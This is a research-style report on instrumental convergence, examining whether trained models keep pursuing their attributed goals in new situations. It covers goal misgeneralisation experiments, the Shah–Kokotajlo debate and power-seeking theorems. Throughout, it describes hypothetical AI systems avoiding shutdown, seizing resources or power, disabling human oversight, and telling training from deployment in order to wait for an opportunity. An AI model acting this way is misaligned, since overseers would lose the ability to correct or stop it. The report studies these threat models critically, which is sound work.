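# Do trained models pursue their attributed goals in new situations? An assumption behind instrumental convergence arguments

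## The assumption and its place in the instrumental convergence argument

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. For example, someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to win an election can both use money, even if neither cares about money itself. Many arguments that advanced AI would try to take power from people use the same reasoning, that power would help the AI achieve whatever it ultimately wants.

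Instrumental convergence applies to agents that have goals and are good at pursuing them, which a trained AI model may or may not be. Developers train a modern model until it does well on a range of tasks, rather than writing a goal into it. An observer then ascribes to it a goal that makes sense of its behaviour. This is its *attributed goal*, whether or not anything inside the model represents it. To predict that the model will seek power, one must also assume that in situations unlike its training it will competently act in ways that serve its attributed goal. The literature has no settled name for this assumption, so this report calls it the "generalisation assumption".

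### Omohundro's and Bostrom's versions

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) described "drives" that would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. By drives he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture on that paper, is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, which is a very bad outcome by its own standard, so it will act to prevent this. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the point about switching off to a conditional. If an agent's goal is to play good chess, and it plays none when it is off, then it should try to stay on.

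The conditional is hard to fault, but it assumes an agent that already has the goal. Omohundro's lecture defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal through the actions most likely to accomplish it, and adds that whether the system consists of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else does not matter. This definition includes the generalisation assumption, because a system that stopped choosing effective actions in unfamiliar surroundings would not count as intelligent there.

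The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across many final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and resources. For example, an agent whose final goal concerns the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself.

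Bostrom qualifies most of the list. An agent that lacks easily obtained technology, or has rivals as strong as itself, may not benefit on balance from acquiring more resources. An agent may even have reason to change its own final goals, for instance to make a promise credible. But "intelligence" in the paper means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so competence is again part of the definition. The paper closes with a system that wants only to calculate digits of pi and may cooperate with people for as long as that yields the most digits. If its situation changed so that destroying humanity would yield more, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". This follows for an agent that is stipulated to want digits and reason well, but drawing the same conclusion about a trained model requires further premises if all we know is that it has cooperated so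 far.

### The argument step by step

Current AI models get their behaviour from training. In reinforcement learning, a developer sets tasks, a reward function scores what the model does, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The result is a *policy*, a mapping from situations to actions. The model's *training distribution* consists of the situations it met during training and how often it met each one. *Distribution shift* occurs when later situations differ from these, and a situation that differs from them in kind is *off-distribution*.

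Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, apply these ideas to large models that first learn to predict large amounts of data and then undergo reinforcement learning on human feedback. They assume for simplicity that training ends before deployment begins. Under this assumption, reward does not correct the model when it encounters unfamiliar situations after deployment, so its behavior there depends on how it extrapolates.

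With these terms, the argument from training to power-seeking runs as follows:

1. In training, a model behaves in a certain way and earns high reward.
2. A goal G would explain that behaviour, so an observer attributes G to the model.
3. In a new situation, unlike those in training, the model still has goal G.
4. In that situation the model pursues G competently: it finds actions that serve G and takes them.
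5. Gaining or keeping power there would serve G.
6. The model therefore seeks power there.

Omohundro and Bostrom mostly argue for step 5, and a theorem on shutdown avoidance formalises the inference for one case. The generalisation assumption consists of steps 3 and 4, that the goal persists and that the model is competent at pursuing it.

Without those two steps, the remaining premises can all be true while the conclusion is false. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) describes a machine made of a huge number of if-then reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway, which together keep a house tidy. An observer would reasonably say that its goal is a tidy house. Yet even if locking its off switch would keep the house tidy for longer, the machine would leave the switch alone, because it has no reflex for off switches and does not look for new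 ways to keep the house tidy. Grace calls such machines "weak pseudo-agents" and imagines an economy with many similar systems, including one that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It plans and forecasts, but it has no tendency to remake the world for Walmart's sake. The example shows that the inference has a gap, but it does not establish how many trained models work this way.

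The argument depends more on competence than on persistence. If competence fails, the model will not arrive at power as a means to any goal, whatever goal we attribute to it. If only persistence fails, the model is still a capable agent with some other goal, and instrumental convergence is the claim that power would serve a great many goals. A defender of the argument can therefore weaken step 3 to the claim that the model will have *some* goal that power would serve. But the training record no longer supports a prediction about which goal that will be, so the defender needs an independent reason to expect a far-reaching goal rather than a harmless one.

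### The other premises

Even with steps 3 and 4, "power would serve the goal" does not by itself imply "the model seeks power". In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that people too often leave the instrumental convergence thesis vague. Carlsmith also set out conditions that an AI must meet before it would rationally try to take over, and a later essay sorts them into agency, motivation and incentive prerequisites.

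The agency prerequisites spell out much of what step 4 requires. The model must be able to search over plans, choose between them by some criterion and carry them out. Its behaviour in the case at hand must also come from such planning. The ability alone does not guarantee this, since a language model may be able to write an excellent plan without choosing its own words by predicting their consequences. The model must also stick to a plan long enough to complete it, and its search must include plans for gaining power, which requires enough knowledge of the world to recognise that such plans exist.

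Step 5 requires goals that meet the motivation prerequisites. Some of the model's motivation must concern outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for the model to gain power and then use it. For example, a model with ten minutes to finish a coding task might in principle benefit from more computing power, but it may not have time to get it by hacking.

The incentives as a whole must also favour the attempt. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal from her company by hacking its payment system. She thinks her chances are about even. Success would bring some $10 million and a life on the run, and failure might mean the police. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how content she is with her job, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds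 the same gap in Bostrom's formulation, which moves from the claim that certain things would be useful to the claim that agents will pursue them. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many aims, but not enough to justify the time he would spend pursuing it and the likelihood of failure. For some goals, pursuing power is a bad idea because it gets in the way. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by hoarding resources.

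Carlsmith expects the agency and motivation prerequisites, or something close to them, to hold by default, because companies want systems that can carry out a week-long coding project or run a business. The time horizon is the hardest of these to judge, since many useful tasks are short. Carlsmith is much less sure about the incentives. Much of the classic literature avoided this problem by imagining a superintelligence that could take over the world easily and by many routes. Such a system would have little to fear from failure, and if it had scruples about one route, it could take another.

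### CoinRun: competence without the intended goal

An early experiment with small neural networks shows that a model can remain competent in a new situation without pursuing the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places within reach, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

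The reward was correct, since the agent received it for getting coins and for nothing else. But in the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" required the same behaviour, and the agent had learned something closer to "go right". This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though its training feedback was correct. To check whether the agent was heading for the wall itself, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right.

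Success rates alone can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, a standard trained agent got the relocated coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

A model can also fail off-distribution by breaking down. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of the path a policy takes. One is that the policy is an agent optimising some reward function, and the other is that it is a "device", a policy with no goal behind it. The probability of the path under each explanation is an average over the candidate reward functions or policies, weighted by their prior plausibility. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if reward is low but the observed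 paths are more probable under the agent explanation. In a small grid maze, the researchers calculated a 0.9999 probability of being an agent for a policy that reliably walked to the place where the target used to be. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random once its starting square changed. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so the distinction there rests on judgement.

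Steps 5 and 6 do not apply to a policy that has broken down. Such a policy may cause accidents, but it will not overcome obstacles to gain power. Ngo and colleagues point out that improvements in capability also affect the two failures differently. A policy might plan with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions make such a policy less likely to break down, but they also make it more effective at reaching the wrong outcome if the scores are wrong.

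In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent uses keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless to it. The agent was more likely repeating behaviour that had led to reward in training than acquiring resources to serve a goal, though an observer could mistake one for the other. A model could in principle come to accumulate power in the same way, but its behaviour would then not result from step 5, and instrumental convergence would not explain it.

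### Which situations count as new

Every test level in CoinRun was new in a weak sense, because an algorithm generates the levels with endlessly varied layouts. The agent could cope with unfamiliar layouts, but it failed to pursue the intended goal after a different kind of change, when the coin was no longer at the end of the level, where it had always been in training. A language model reading a sentence nobody has written before is like the agent facing a new layout. The generalisation assumption concerns situations as unfamiliar as a real chance to take power, such as an opportunity to disable human oversight permanently.

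In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in it. In the 2023 *CoinRun* paper, an agent that kept learning in the altered levels, without any information about reward, turned back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. The first two remedies depend on putting suitable examples into training, and the third on further learning in the new situation. Developers can stage an opportunity to take power and train on that, but a staged opportunity may differ from a real one in ways that a capable model could detect. Ngo and colleagues describe how a policy might use such differences to work out whether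 it is in training. Further learning in the new situation would require giving the model a real opportunity to take power.

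## What attributing a goal to a model does and does not predict

Developers cannot safely find out whether a model would take power by giving it a real opportunity, so people predict its behaviour from the goal they attribute to it. In 1971, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we ascribe goals to things because doing so helps us predict them. Someone playing against a chess computer usually can't trace its program step by step, but they can assume that it wants to win, work out which moves are good, and expect one of those. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. We can adopt it without knowing whether anything inside the computer resembles a wish to win, but we have reason to do so only where its predictions come true.

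*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of the usual AI takeover stories, applies Dennett's idea to a laboratory rat trained to press a lever when a note sounds. In training the rat starts three steps from the lever, so a neutral record of its behaviour would list the note, three steps forward, a lowered paw and a food pellet. The experimenter then sounds the note with the rat six steps away. The rat will take three steps and paw at the air if it has only learned a series of movements, but it will walk all six steps and press the lever if that is what it has learned to do. Anyone who expects the rat to reach the lever is treating it as an agent.

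Attributing a goal here is shorthand for predicting behavior in cases the experimenter has not tried. "The rat walks towards the lever" implies that a rat N steps away will take N steps, and "the rat pushes the lever" implies that it would not move its paw if the lever were missing. The training record does not show whether either prediction is true, because the rat was always three steps from the lever.

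The six-step trial does not fully identify the rat's goal. "Press the lever" and "get food" both predict that the rat will walk six steps. They would predict different behaviour if the experimenter disconnected the lever and left a pile of pellets in the opposite corner, and the trial gives no reason to prefer either prediction.

### Coherence and flexibility

According to *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, ascribing a goal to a rat means ascribing two properties to it, internal coherence and behavioural flexibility. A system is *internally coherent* in a set of environments if its parts work together towards one outcome there, so that treating it as directed at that outcome improves our predictions. It is *behaviourally flexible* if it can consistently get round obstacles to whatever it is directed at. For example, a rat that goes to a lever would be more flexible if it still reached the lever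 after an experimenter put barriers in its path.

An ant infected with a certain parasite lacks coherence. It forages and mates like other ants, but every night it climbs to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat it. The parasite needs this to happen to complete its life cycle. Foraging helps keep the ant alive but climbing endangers it, so no single outcome explains what the ant does over a whole day. The ant may still be flexible in pursuing each of these conflicting ends, for example by finding its way around a pebble whether it is foraging or climbing.

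A cactus is coherent without being flexible. Its spines deter herbivores, and we can explain why it grows them by saying that its parts work towards survival. But it also grows them in a greenhouse, where there are no herbivores. Attributing the goal of survival to the cactus would therefore lead us to predict, wrongly, that it stops wasting material on spines once it is safe.

Coherence and flexibility correspond roughly to the two parts of the generalisation assumption. A model's goal persists in a new situation only if its coherence extends there, and the model pursues the goal competently only if it is flexible there. A system can have either property in some environments and lack it in others. The ant is incoherent over a day, but someone who watched it only while it foraged would have no reason to suspect this.

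*Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that developers are training AI systems to be coherent and flexible. Given a prompt, a language model's components work together to help the user, and developers want agents built from such models to cope when a calculator is missing or a piece of code won't run. The essay therefore accepts theorising about the goals of future models as reasonable. It questions the takeover stories' stronger assumption that training will by default give models preferences, in every context, about outcomes beyond the current task, and that models will plan to bring those outcomes about. A model could be flexible and coherent in helping whoever is using it without having such preferences.

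Attributing a goal to a language model has sometimes predicted its behaviour well. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of the kind behind ChatGPT, to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French. Ngo and colleagues used this as an example of a model learning a more general goal than its training required. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a review of their paper, accepts the example but objects that a general goal of obedience is far from a goal broad enough in scope to threaten civilisation. InstructGPT had also been trained on plenty of French text before anyone trained it to follow instructions, so instructions in French were a much less novel situation for it than a first real chance to escape control would be for a model.

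### Shah's two tests

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked whether any definition of "objective" could pass two tests when applied to systems built by deep learning (the training of large neural networks). A definition is *probable* if we can be confident that future deep learning systems will have objectives in that sense. It is *predictive* if knowing a system's objective would let us predict what the system does in novel situations.

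Shah argued that none of the available definitions passes both tests. Having one that did would mean knowing how future systems generalise, and nobody understands deep learning well enough to know that. Shah was still willing to make some predictions, such as that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would continue an unfamiliar English sentence with more English. But that prediction does not require attributing an objective to the model, and it concerns a situation very similar to those in training.

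Some definitions are structural, which means that they identify the objective with a particular thing in the training process or inside the model. Others are behavioural and infer the objective from what the model does. Shah considered two of each, and gave separate verdicts on a strict and a loose reading where the definition allowed both:

| What counts as the objective | Probable? | Predictive? |
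|---|---|---|
| The reward function used in training | Yes | No |
| The target of an internal search, where a large circuit scores outcomes | No | Yes |
| The target of an internal search, where anything like optimisation counts | Yes | No |
| Any function that the model maximises in every situation | Yes | No |
| A simple function that the model maximises in every situation | No | Yes |
| A function that the model maximises in training | Yes | No |

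### Objectives as part of the training process or the model

The training reward passes the first test because a model trained by reinforcement learning always has one. It fails the second because current models do not reliably keep pursuing it in new situations. Shah thought they typically just break. Sometimes they competently do something else, as when the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on CoinRun ran past the coin. Shah left open whether future systems will pursue their training reward.

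More basically, there is reason to doubt that the reward function could settle what a model does in new situations, because the training algorithm uses only the scores it receives. If two reward functions give the same scores in every training situation but different scores elsewhere, training with either one would produce the same model. In the original CoinRun levels, for example, rewarding the agent for reaching the right-hand end instead of for collecting the coin would have made no difference to its training, so the choice between those two rewards cannot explain what it does when the coin is moved.

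The next candidate is the target of a search inside the model. On the strict reading, a large circuit in the network scores possible outcomes by some metric, much as a chess program's evaluation function scores positions, and the network chooses actions that lead to high-scoring outcomes. If we knew that a model worked this way, and knew its metric, we could expect it to aim for whichever outcome would score highest in a new situation. But Shah saw no strong reason to think that trained networks must have this structure. On the loose reading, the model only has to do something *like* optimisation towards some goal. That is much more likely to be true, but it isn't enough to predict what the model will do when its usual methods no longer serve the goal.

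Even if training tends to favour simple solutions, it may not produce a single search with a single target. One could defend the strict reading by arguing that such a search is simpler than a large collection of tricks, but Shah gives a counterexample in which several quite simple algorithms would succeed. Developers take an agent that knows a lot about the real world and train it to solve simply connected mazes, which have no loops and so only one path between any two points. The agent could search a map of the maze for a route to the exit. It could follow one wall, which would eventually take it everywhere in the maze. It could also fill in dead ends, repeatedly blocking off every square that has only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the exit, until only the route was left.

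These algorithms behave differently once a maze has loops. A search will still find a route. An agent that follows a wall may circle forever if the exit lies beside a separate section of wall. Filling in dead ends will not remove a loop, because every square on the loop has at least two open neighbours, so an agent that uses this method may be left with several routes and no way to choose between them. Even the agent that searches may consider only moves within the maze. Its success in training gives us little reason to expect it to use its knowledge of the world to stop someone from switching it off halfway to the exit.

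At least one real network appears to have learned to fill in dead ends. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* examines a network that processes an image by applying the same operations repeatedly. In training, the network received pictures of simply connected mazes and had to colour the path between two marked points white and everything else black. Plots of its output over 40 repetitions suggest that it eliminates dead ends until only the path remains. This method never compares one route with another, though an observer would naturally say that the network is looking for the path. The network only labels images and lacks the general knowledge of Shah's agent, but it is an example of training producing a simple method that does not search over outcomes.

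Shah thought that a definition somewhere between the strict and loose readings might pass both tests, but did not know of one. *High-level interpretability*, a later research agenda, tries to find one. It defines an objective as the criterion that an agent's internal mechanism uses to select actions leading to its target outcome. The mechanism may be a search, a set of rules of thumb or a mixture, so even a thermostat has an objective. Its objective is the stored temperature that determines when the heating comes on. The hope is that an overseer could find the criterion inside a model and use it to identify the target outcome before the model brings it about.

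The agenda's experiments used networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through mazes. One had learned to go to a piece of cheese and another to go to the top right-hand corner. The experiments also used *probes*, small models trained to predict an object's location from the activity in one layer of a network. Probes on the middle and later layers located the cheese more accurately for the cheese-seeking network than for the corner-seeking one or an untrained one. When the maze also contained a red gem, the cheese-seeking network's later layers carried much less information about the gem, which was irrelevant to its task, than about the cheese.

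This is some evidence that a network tracks its target. But the probes also did well at finding the mouse, whose position the network needs to choose a route even though that position is not the target. *High-level interpretability* acknowledges that its criteria cannot yet separate objectives from other information that a model uses to choose actions. The researchers also knew beforehand what each network pursued. To pass the predictive test, the method would have to identify an unknown target and then correctly predict what the network does in a kind of maze that the network has never encountered.

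### Objectives inferred from behaviour

An observer might instead look for a function that the model's behaviour maximises, both in training and in every other situation that could fairly arise. (Shah excluded cases such as an adversary rewriting the model's internal numbers.) Without further conditions, such a function always exists. For any policy π that always picks the same action after the same history, we can define U as 1 for any course of events in which every action matches π, and 0 for all others. A model that follows π always gets 1, the highest possible value, so its behaviour maximises U. The same construction works for an expert chess player, a machine that twitches at fixed intervals and a rock, whose function gives 1 for doing nothing.

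The function U is useless for prediction because nobody can write it down without already knowing what π does in every situation. Knowing only that a model maximises *some* function of this kind does not help either, because every policy maximises one. The same problem limits what we can conclude from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a result in decision theory that is sometimes cited to show that rational agents maximise something. According to the theorem, if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy certain consistency conditions, its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. But we need to know the preferences before we can construct that function, and they can be about anything, including performing a particular twitch at a particular time.

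Shah had earlier used this point against the argument that advanced AI will be goal-directed because inconsistent choices leave an agent worse off. Grace (2021) defended a version of that argument, in which an agent that cares about anything at all gets more of what it cares about by making its choices consistent. Shah agreed that this could explain how a weakly goal-directed system becomes more strongly goal-directed. He thought the argument was weaker at the earlier step, from being intelligent to being even weakly goal-directed, which mathematics alone does not establish.

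The obvious remedy is to require that the function be simple, like "the number of paperclips in the world". A model that maximised that number in every situation would predictably make paperclips, and would take power wherever doing so led to more of them. But this narrower definition may not apply to real models. We do not know whether they behave consistently across all situations, and Shah found no strong argument that deep learning produces systems with simple functions of this kind.

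The last candidate is a function that explains the model's behaviour in training, which is closest to how people ordinarily attribute goals. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself several board games, chooses moves that tend to win at Go, so it makes sense to say that its objective is to win, even though it does not play perfectly. But many functions fit the same training behaviour and imply different actions in other situations. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the set of goals consistent with the training rewards and assumes that the trained agent has learned one of them. This does not determine which goal the agent learned, and the maze example shows why picking the simplest one does not solve the problem.

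A further ambiguity would remain even if we had watched the model in every possible situation, because inferring what an agent wants from what it does requires an assumption about how good it is at getting what it wants. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a poor player who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose. In general, an agent that maximises a reward function R behaves identically to one that minimises −R, and to a device that follows the same policy by rote with no regard for reward. Preferring the simplest of these descriptions does not reliably pick out the true one, since the wrong ones may be about as simple.

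Whether a model fails because it lacks skill or because it has a different goal hardly matters for predicting the same unchanged model, but it matters for predicting what a more capable version will do. Chess lessons would help a poor player who wants to win lose less often, but they would give a strong player who wants to lose no reason to win more. If we attribute a goal to a model and then imagine it pursuing that goal with greater skill, we assume that it has failed so far because it lacked skill. The model's behaviour alone does not support that assumption. We make it about other people because we already have a good idea of what people want and what mistakes they tend to make.

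### Why goal-talk works for people

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Shah that the same reasoning would forbid us to say that people have goals. He considered this absurd, since theorising about people's motives is often a good way to predict what they do. He also argued that human brains are very large neural networks that learn to perform diverse tasks in diverse environments, so our ability to predict people from their motives is some evidence that we will be able to predict advanced AI in the same way.

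Shah accepted part of the comparison and argued that it supports caution. Two arguments about people reach false conclusions because they treat human goals too literally. One is that a person who pursues an objective will therefore seek power and try to wipe out everyone else. The other is that people will all have the same objectives and never come into conflict because they grow up in very similar environments. When we say that Alice is trying to advance her career, we don't mean that she cares about nothing else, and listeners understand this. Bob can be trying to win a game of chess without wanting to turn the universe into computers to guarantee the win. Omohundro's chess-playing robot has a goal in a much stronger sense than Bob does.

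Kokotajlo was willing to add the same caveats to claims about AI and thought the instrumental convergence argument would survive them. A goal does not have to be someone's only concern, or govern their behaviour perfectly, to give them a reason to want resources. Shah agreed that people seize some opportunities to gain power when nobody would catch or punish them. But they also pass up many, and Shah thought it would be a mistake to be confident that people are very power-seeking.

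Shah and Kokotajlo disagreed more about whether the success of attributing goals to people carries over to machines. Shah pointed out that we have vast experience with other people, and that knowing from introspection what it is like to want something gives us good evidence about other humans. Shah said we have neither advantage with AI. Kokotajlo suggested that we would surely theorise about the goals of aliens who landed yesterday, or of octopuses that a cult had bred for intelligence for a hundred years. Shah would still have preferred to predict their behaviour directly, though people could learn a lot about the octopuses by watching them. If all we knew about the aliens was that they had done X, Shah might well predict that they would continue to do X. That would be much like saying that X was their goal, but Shah would be much less confident in the prediction than Kokotajlo.

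Another participant objected to Kokotajlo's phrase "massive neural nets". Networks can differ so much in design that understanding one helps little in understanding another. Learning many tasks in many environments is a more promising basis for the comparison, because the tasks' demands might lead very different systems to behave similarly. That would have to be shown, however, and humans are only one example.

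Kokotajlo extended the analogy with a thought experiment. Someone uploads a randomly chosen modern American, runs the upload at a thousand times normal speed and makes a billion copies. The copies work throughout the economy while training keeps making them more capable, until they could take over the world. Kokotajlo's gut estimate was a 90% chance that they would seize power and a 15% chance that the result would be an existential catastrophe. The estimates were 96% and 25% for a person from some time in the past 10,000 years, 98% and 75% for an intelligent octopus, and 98% and 95% for an artificial neural network. Kokotajlo based these estimates on the history of conquests, coups and the treatment of animals, which suggests that large differences in power are dangerous when values also differ.

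Shah agreed that an enslaved human who could end the enslavement by taking over would probably do so, unless the training had made the work enjoyable. But we expect this because we know how people feel about being enslaved. Shah thought that even if the story ended in disaster, the reasons would be quite different from those in the usual argument about misaligned AI. The history of conquest may be evidence of what happens to the weak when the strong have other values. It gives much less support to the 98% figure for a neural network, because everyone in that history was human and wanted things as humans do.

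Kokotajlo's reply shows that talking about goals can be useful without a strict definition of a goal. Nobody has located a utility function in Alice's brain, yet we can predict that she will apply for a promotion. Shah explained that this prediction works because we have seen many people with careers and know roughly when they will put something else first. He expected people to gain similar experience with AI systems over time. That experience will help most in situations similar to those people have already observed, and people will have the least experience with situations where an AI system has a real chance to take power.

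### Stating the prediction directly

Shah avoids saying that an AI "has an objective" and instead states the claim about generalisation directly: the system tended to do X in training, and we should expect it to do Z in new situation Y, for reason R. People usually have a claim like this in mind when they mention an objective, and writing it out lets others criticise the reason.

An observer of CoinRun, for example, might have predicted that the agent would collect a coin in the middle of the level, because only coins earned reward. Once this reason is stated, its flaw is easy to see, since running to the right had earned just as much reward. For the rat, a better reason to expect six steps would be that it had already adjusted its stride to small changes in its starting position.

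The same standard applies to reassuring predictions. A model's consistent helpfulness doesn't show that it would leave human oversight alone if it got a real chance to disable it, because a model that was waiting for a better opportunity could have been just as helpful in training. To support the prediction, R would have to distinguish a model that would leave oversight alone from one that was waiting.

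Suppose someone predicts that a model trained on coding tasks will disable oversight because it could then write more code. This reason only concerns what would serve the attributed goal. To support the prediction, they also need a reason to think the model chooses its actions by working out what would serve that goal. Shah reviewed several arguments that highly capable systems would choose actions this way and found them plausible enough to justify work on AI alignment, but too weak to justify confidence that disaster would follow without that work.

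## From a learned goal to avoiding shutdown: the formal result

Training usually leaves open which goal a model has learned, but this would matter less if the same action were best under most candidate goals in a new situation. Krakovna and Kramar prove a result of this kind about shutdown. They consider an agent that has learned some goal that fits its training and then reaches a state it has never visited, where one available action shuts it down. Under certain assumptions, shutting down is the best action for only a minority of the goals the agent could have learned. The proof adapts a counting argument from two earlier papers by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

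### Counting goals by shuffling rewards

The setting is a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of an agent making choices. It has a finite number of states, d, and the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, so we can write it as a list of d numbers, the *reward vector* θ. The agent collects the reward of each state it enters, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal for θ if it has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

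In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions. There are infinitely many reward functions, so they needed a way to compare how many make each action optimal. They started with any reward vector θ and permuted its entries, so that the same rewards went to different states. The *orbit* of θ is the set of all vectors these permutations can produce. It is finite, so we can count how many of its members make each action optimal.

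Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a choice in the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can go on to eat either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and that nothing else matters. The orbit then has six members:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
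|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Going right is better in four of the six cases, although we have not assumed that Pac-Man values survival for its own sake. Death is best only in the two assignments that give it the 10. In each of these, we can swap death's value with the cherry's or the apple's, which gives two assignments in which survival is best. The four results are all different, so at least twice as many assignments favour survival as favour death.

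Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this for optimal policies. In one version, an agent faces a fork where the futures available after going right include a copy of those available after going left, with the same structure but different states. In every orbit, going right is then optimal for at least as many reward vectors as going left. Another version covers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, so only the states they settle into matter. An agent can never leave a shutdown state, so shutdown is one possible place to settle, but most environments have many others. The agent therefore tends to avoid shutdown.

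The paper calls this tendency power-seeking. It defines the power of a state as the highest total reward the agent could obtain from there, averaged over a range of reward functions (with an adjustment for the reward of the state itself). An action that leads to more power is not always optimal for most goals. In an example from the paper's appendix, one action leads to a state from which the agent can reach any of three final states, while another leads more directly to two of the three. If each final state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the first action leads to more power, because the expected maximum is 3/4 for three states and 2/3 for two. But the first action is optimal only a third of the time, when the third final state has the highest reward. Otherwise, the second action reaches the best final state sooner.

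Turner and colleagues acknowledge two limits of these results. Counting gives every reward function in an orbit the same weight, but designers try to specify good ones, so they will choose some more often than others. Learned policies are also rarely optimal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems do not support a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to predict catastrophe.

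### Decision procedures that we can redirect

Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument does not require optimal choices. Suppose that a decision procedure takes a reward vector as its input and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. It is *retargetable* from A to B if we can switch its choice from A to B by permuting the rewards. More precisely, it is retargetable n times over if there are n permutations that meet three conditions whenever the procedure favours A:

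1. Each permutation makes the procedure favour B instead.
2. Each permuted vector is still in the set of reward vectors under consideration.
3. Different permutations never produce the same vector, even when they start from different members of the orbit.

In every orbit, therefore, at least n times as many vectors lead to B as lead to A. Each vector that leads to A yields n vectors that lead to B, and the third condition ensures that none of these is counted twice. So at most 1/(n+1) of the vectors in the orbit lead to A, and at least n/(n+1) lead to B or are ties. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, so at least 2/3 of the vectors lead to B or are ties, which matches the table.

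Many procedures meet these conditions. An agent that always picks the *worst* outcome also survives in four of the six Pac-Man cases, because death is the worst outcome in only two of them. The same holds for an agent that usually picks the best outcome but sometimes makes mistakes, as long as it is more likely to pick better outcomes. But the theorem does not apply to a procedure that always goes left, whatever the rewards, because that procedure is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli call it "stubborn".

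For a trained agent, the relevant procedure is the whole training process, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player collects items and moves between rooms full of traps. There are far more possible final screens outside the first room than inside it, so a process that found the best final screen for any reward function would usually train agents to leave. But DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to get out of the first room. Rearranging the rewards for items can't make it train an agent that leaves, because rewards in the other rooms never affect its training. An algorithm that explores the whole level would be much more retargetable.

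Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function. They also caution that a trained agent may not optimise its reward function outside its training distribution.

### Goals that fit the training record

Krakovna and Kramar address two problems with applying these results to trained agents. First, an agent may learn a goal other than its training reward. Second, developers shape the goals that agents learn, so we cannot treat a learned goal as a random choice from all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar's proof therefore counts only the goals that fit the agent's training.

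They divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward vector for which the trained agent's action in each training state is the best available. In CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level. It also includes much stranger goals, such as a reward vector that favours the coin in the training levels and standing still in all others, because this fits the agent's behaviour in training just as well.

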